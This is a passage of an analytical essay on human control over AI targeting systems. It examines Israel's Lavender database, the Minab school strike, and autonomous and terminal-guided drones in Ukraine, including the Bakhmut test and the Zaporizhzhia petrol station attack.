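| Predictability | About one in ten wrong in a sample | No published error rate, but known problems with old data |
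| Accountability | Israel denies that Lavender identifies militants | The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October |

Lavender's reported error rate shows a problem with the condition of predictability. An officer who knew that 10% of the names were wrong could predict the system's overall performance quite well, but could not tell which names were wrong without looking at the evidence, and a 20-second check left no time for that. The army had measured the machine's errors and, on this account, accepted them instead of using the measurement to direct reviewers to doubtful cases.

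In Minab, the relevant knowledge was spread across the organisation. An analyst knew about the changes, the people responsible for the database knew it contained old entries, and the officers who bypassed the warnings knew somebody should look again. Nobody who knew the building was a school seems to have had the authority to take it off the list. More time would have helped only if the final approver had used it to check information outside the database.

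There were also fewer and fewer people who might have done so. The letter from Crow's office cites reports that Central Command's staff for preventing and responding to civilian harm had fallen from more than ten to one full-time employee, and that the staff of a specialist Pentagon centre had fallen from more than 30 to seven. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

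Size explains part of the difference between the wars. A classifier that marks 37,000 people creates more doubtful cases than a unit can examine unless commanders assign enough staff. The error in Minab, however, could have happened with a paper list. In 1999, for example, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners located the wrong building and databases did not show the embassy's new location. Maven may have changed how many old entries planners could turn into strikes on the same day.

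Both governments have also made it hard to hold anyone accountable. If Lavender is only a database, as the IDF maintains, then nobody has to justify accepting a 10% error rate. CNN's sources said that US Central Command let only a few officers see the investigators' interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them. Within weeks of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US military changed who could authorise a launch, but four months after Minab, some of the people choosing targets in Iran apparently could not read about what had gone wrong there.

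## Armed drones and machine target selection in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, people formally approved targets before anyone fired. In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts off a drone's pilot before the drone reaches its target, so both armies have been handing more of the attack to software. The resulting weapons, which headlines tend to call "AI drones", are used in three different ways. A pilot may steer the drone to impact, or choose a target and let terminal guidance finish the attack. Or a crew may launch drones into an area where software picks the targets, as in version B of the truck example.

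### Steering to impact

The most common attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft whose pilots watch live video from an onboard camera. The pilot searches for a target, decides to attack it and flies the drone into it, sending commands by radio or through a fibre-optic cable.

The pilot makes the last human decision seconds before impact, while looking at the target, though the view can be poor. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes low-resolution analogue video and signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Still, a pilot who sees a child climb out of the truck can usually turn the drone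 away, except in those last few seconds.

If jamming cuts the link, the drone normally crashes "uselessly into the countryside" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Jamming therefore usually ends this kind of attack, though the explosive may land somewhere nobody chose.

### Letting software finish the attack

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used terminal guidance systems. The pilot flies to the area and looks for a target, with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen. After confirming the target by eye, the pilot switches on the lock, and the software flies the final descent. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections, such as steering towards thinner armour. Ukrainian operators can also override autonomous functions, according to CSIS, but only if the drone can receive their signals.

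Drones typically recognise targets from about 1 km away in combat, and from up to 2 km in good conditions. At an assumed speed of 80 km/h, a drone covers 1 km in 45 seconds. If the link fails just after the drone locks on to a target, the pilot receives no new information during those 45 seconds and cannot call off the attack. Jamming that would bring down a hand-flown drone does not stop one that has locked on, and it removes the pilot's only way to stop it.

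The pilot may also choose the target less precisely than the word "lock" suggests. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told the Reuters journalists Pavlov and Hunder that the software was trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If Mex places the marker roughly when the drone is two or three kilometres from a car, the software adjusts the marker to fit the car. This helps when there is only one car, but if an ambulance is parked beside it, the software selects which vehicle to mark.

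Other software marks a target before the pilot selects one. Мартищенко, in the Ukrainian-language report *«Знайшов – уразив»*, quotes an enthusiast as saying that you may not even see the target, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes software for long-range drones that recognises military equipment and automatically assigns it a tracking marker before the final dive. The pilot still selects the target if they can make out what is inside the square and have time to look, but if they see only a few pixels, they are approving the software's selection, much like the officer in version A.

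Terminal guidance spread quickly. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 (roughly 0.5%) definitely had AI guidance. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for small FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

### How jamming favours machine selection

Russian forces use portable jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres. They once reserved these for the most valuable equipment, but by 2024 the jammers were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to Reuters reporting in The Christian Science Monitor. A pilot can get around such a jammer by locking on to the target from outside the jammer's range.

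Larger jammers cover much more ground. VGI-9 has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed zone, so the pilot can regain control on the far side. But if the jamming covers every place from which the pilot could recognise the target, the pilot cannot lock on to it. The crew can then either send the drone to preset coordinates, which works only if the target does not move, or let software search for a target.

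Ukraine has other reasons to make its drones more autonomous. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with its drones. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that pilots have become prime targets. Russia also has far more soldiers, and CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agree that machines should replace people at the front.

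Armed forces can counter jamming without leaving target selection to machines, because a pilot can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio interference doesn't affect. But the drone has to carry the cable and unwind it as it flies, which limits where it can go, and the enemy can still hunt the pilot.

### What the hit rates measure

| Who reports the figures | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance |
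|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | Around 80%, as a forecast |
| Front-line operators who spoke to CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No separate figure |
| CSIS's own summary, 2025 | Around 10–20% | Around 70–80% |

CSIS says terminal guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, although its ranges for success rates imply an increase of 3.5 to eight times. It also says a crew often needs only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts on average and one that hits 75% of the time needs 1.3. The best pilots gain much less, so terminal guidance largely substitutes for skill. Operators can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

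These figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the equipment, not from a controlled comparison. Crews may have saved guided drones for large vehicles, which are easier to hit. A "hit" means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a tank may survive one.

More importantly for human control, the hit rate doesn't measure whether the target was the right one. A drone that hits a farmer's van may count as a success. When the hit rate rises from 12% to 75%, most attacks on wrongly identified vehicles succeed instead of failing. An army that adopts terminal guidance without improving its identification will therefore kill more people by mistake for the same number of launches.

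### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that software had already chosen and killed human targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises the magazine's account of a single test two years earlier. A crew sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

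The drones had no link to the crew and sent back no video. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew other drones into the area to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy said they found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

UNITED24 Media, which has links to the Ukrainian state, describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence that this happened. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The inspection could have shown bodies and a damaged truck, but it would not by itself prove that these drones hit them, rather than a shell the day before. The account also does not explain what happened to most of the ten drones. A drone maker has a commercial interest in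 such a story, although admitting to a practice that Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits also carries some risk.

The test was technically plausible. By March 2025, the Ukrainian company ZIR System had told CSIS that its software could search for and attack targets within a specified zone without communications. Yet CSIS concluded in the same report that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Either its interviewees did not know about the test, they chose not to mention it, or the test was less autonomous than Kokhanovskyy says. Public reports may therefore not reliably show what armies have already tried.

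The ministry's rules require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an attack. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times's reporting, says that no deaths from those tests are known. A ministry can ban a weapon from general use and still test it without contradiction, but the ban does not protect people in the test area if the tests take place in combat.

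### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer, of the New York Times, that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once there, its software was supposed to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. They gave several kinds of evidence:

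- The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so experts could read its terrain images, which kept it on course, and code that listed the kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

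The lack of an antenna rules out a remote pilot, but a drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either, and the minicomputer could have been there just for navigation. The case that the machine selected the target therefore depends mainly on the code. Ukrainian officials and the experts working with them have described it, but outsiders have not confirmed their account. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model from the photographs. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article.

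It is also unclear whether the software had started choosing a target. According to Kramer, the drone was still trying to navigate towards the petrol station when it hit the wall. If so, neither a person nor a machine selected the three people who died, and the immediate cause was a navigation failure that a much simpler weapon could have had. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. That description applies whether or not the software had started choosing a target.

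Calling the drone "fully autonomous" may also exaggerate how much of the target selection its operators left to it. If they intended it to hit any one of the propane tanks at this petrol station, they had arguably selected a specific group of targets, and the weapon might be only semi-autonomous under the American definition. If it would have attacked any propane tank it detected on the way, it was autonomous.

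Either way, people chose the petrol station as the target. Local air defence officials say Russia has been testing these drones against pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. Unless the station was supplying the army, it was a civilian object, and a drone that worked perfectly might have killed more people by blowing up the tanks. Better target recognition would not have protected people there, because the drone was meant to recognise the tanks.

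Russia seems likely to continue its tests in Zaporizhzhia, which Ukrainian officials say began in May. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study, cites Ukrainian intelligence on Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. Such weapons were still not widely used in November, according to an AFP report in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026).

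### Crew, drone and team

Under the 2024 definitions, a team needs a feedback loop between the human and the machine. A pilot who steers a drone to impact is in that loop throughout. With terminal guidance, the loop lasts through the search and the choice of target, and may end when the software takes over. The crew in Kokhanovskyy's account had no loop with its drones after launch, so the crew and drones were not a team. The crew did learn the results and could have changed the next launch, but the same is true of artillery, which the definitions treat as a tool.

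Small Wars Journal presents human-machine teaming and greater autonomy as alternatives Washington must choose between. The choice is less clear-cut for a drone with terminal guidance, because jamming may cut its link to the operator partway through an attack and leave it to continue autonomously.

| Condition | Steering to impact | Terminal guidance | Machine selection after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
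| Information | Live but often poor video of the target | What the pilot saw when locking on, perhaps from 1 km | The area and kind of target, but not the particular one |
| Time | Until seconds before impact | Until the lock, then only while the link works | Only before launch |
| Power to refuse or stop | While the link works, and losing it normally ends the attack | While the link works, but losing it does not end the attack | None after launch in the two reported cases |
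| Predictability | Depends on the pilot and the jamming | Good for a lone vehicle, worse for one among several | No published error rates |
| Accountability | The pilot saw and chose the target | The pilot chose it, perhaps with the software's help | The commander chose the area, but may never learn what the drone saw |

Accountability doesn't necessarily get worse as the machine does more. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, though, investigators say they recovered the drone's instructions from its wreckage, which was possible only because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. They could not have recovered a human pilot's intentions this way. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its own software so that Russia cannot copy it. This is sensible, but independent investigators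 would then depend on Ukraine to keep records of each launch and hand them over.

### Limits set before launch

If nobody can intervene after launch, any human control has to come from orders given beforehand. The military argument for relying on those orders is that a commander can limit where a drone searches, how long it searches, and what it may attack. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the French defence ministry's AI agency told AFP that a commander's "appropriate control" varies with the system and the operational context. Some experts even argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell falls without detecting what it will hit.

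Before a long-range strike, one Ukrainian drone operator usually receives a 15- to 20-page target analysis with satellite images and a minute-by-minute plan. With this preparation, a commander striking a fixed target such as an oil refinery may know far more about it than an FPV pilot knows about a truck they have just spotted.

Limiting autonomous weapons to certain types of target works best where few civilians could be mistaken for targets. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat among civilians. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and once authorised fire at the wrong location, wounding two of the platoon's own soldiers. That incident is odd evidence for human judgement, and Ramos partly concedes this by saying that AI might have flagged the contradictions, but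 the distinction between these settings is persuasive. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, plans sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench and take off to destroy incoming FPV drones. These sentries could attack many times without a person deciding on each target, and the drones they attacked would carry no people.

Limiting attacks to certain types of target is harder on the ground. Mex's software recognises cars and motorcycles because soldiers use them, but civilians use them too.

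The main objection to relying on limits is that civilians may enter the area after launch. A short time limit reduces that risk but does not remove it. Suppose one civilian enters a field every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/120), which is under 2% for a two-minute search and 28% for a 40-minute one.

The time is counted from when somebody last looked at the field rather than from the start of the search. If the field is 20 km away and the drone flies at 80 km/h, it takes 15 minutes to arrive. After a two-minute search, 17 minutes have passed and the chance is about 13%. A second drone could watch the field in the meantime, but the jamming that prevents a pilot from steering the attack might also block its video. Limits set before launch are therefore weakest under jamming, which is also what makes machine selection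 attractive.

The commander's comparison with artillery shells, which nobody can recall either, is fair only for a brief search at short range, when the commander had good reason to think the place was empty. Nobody could assume that about a petrol station in a city.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, worries that this kind of control could let operators escape blame. Once jamming cuts the link, only their actions before launch bear on their liability, and the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". This understates their choice, because by Kramer's account they also picked the petrol station, where they should have expected people. Prosecutors could build a case on that decision if they could ever identify and arrest the operators. The concern about escaping blame is stronger when a commander sends a drone over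 an apparently empty field and it kills somebody who has just walked into it.

The ICRC blog essay *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) repeats the call to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would cover the Bakhmut test, in which the reported dead were soldiers, but not the Zaporizhzhia drone, which killed three civilians but was apparently searching for propane tanks. Only the ICRC's proposed limits on other autonomous weapons, such as keeping them away from civilians, would have applied to that drone.

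Even where there are no civilians, a soldier may be trying to surrender. A captured Russian soldier quoted by CSIS remembered seeing only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until surrendering. A pilot watching the video can recognise raised hands and turn the drone away. The drones that Kokhanovskyy described were meant to kill everything they detected, and nobody could have intervened to spare someone.
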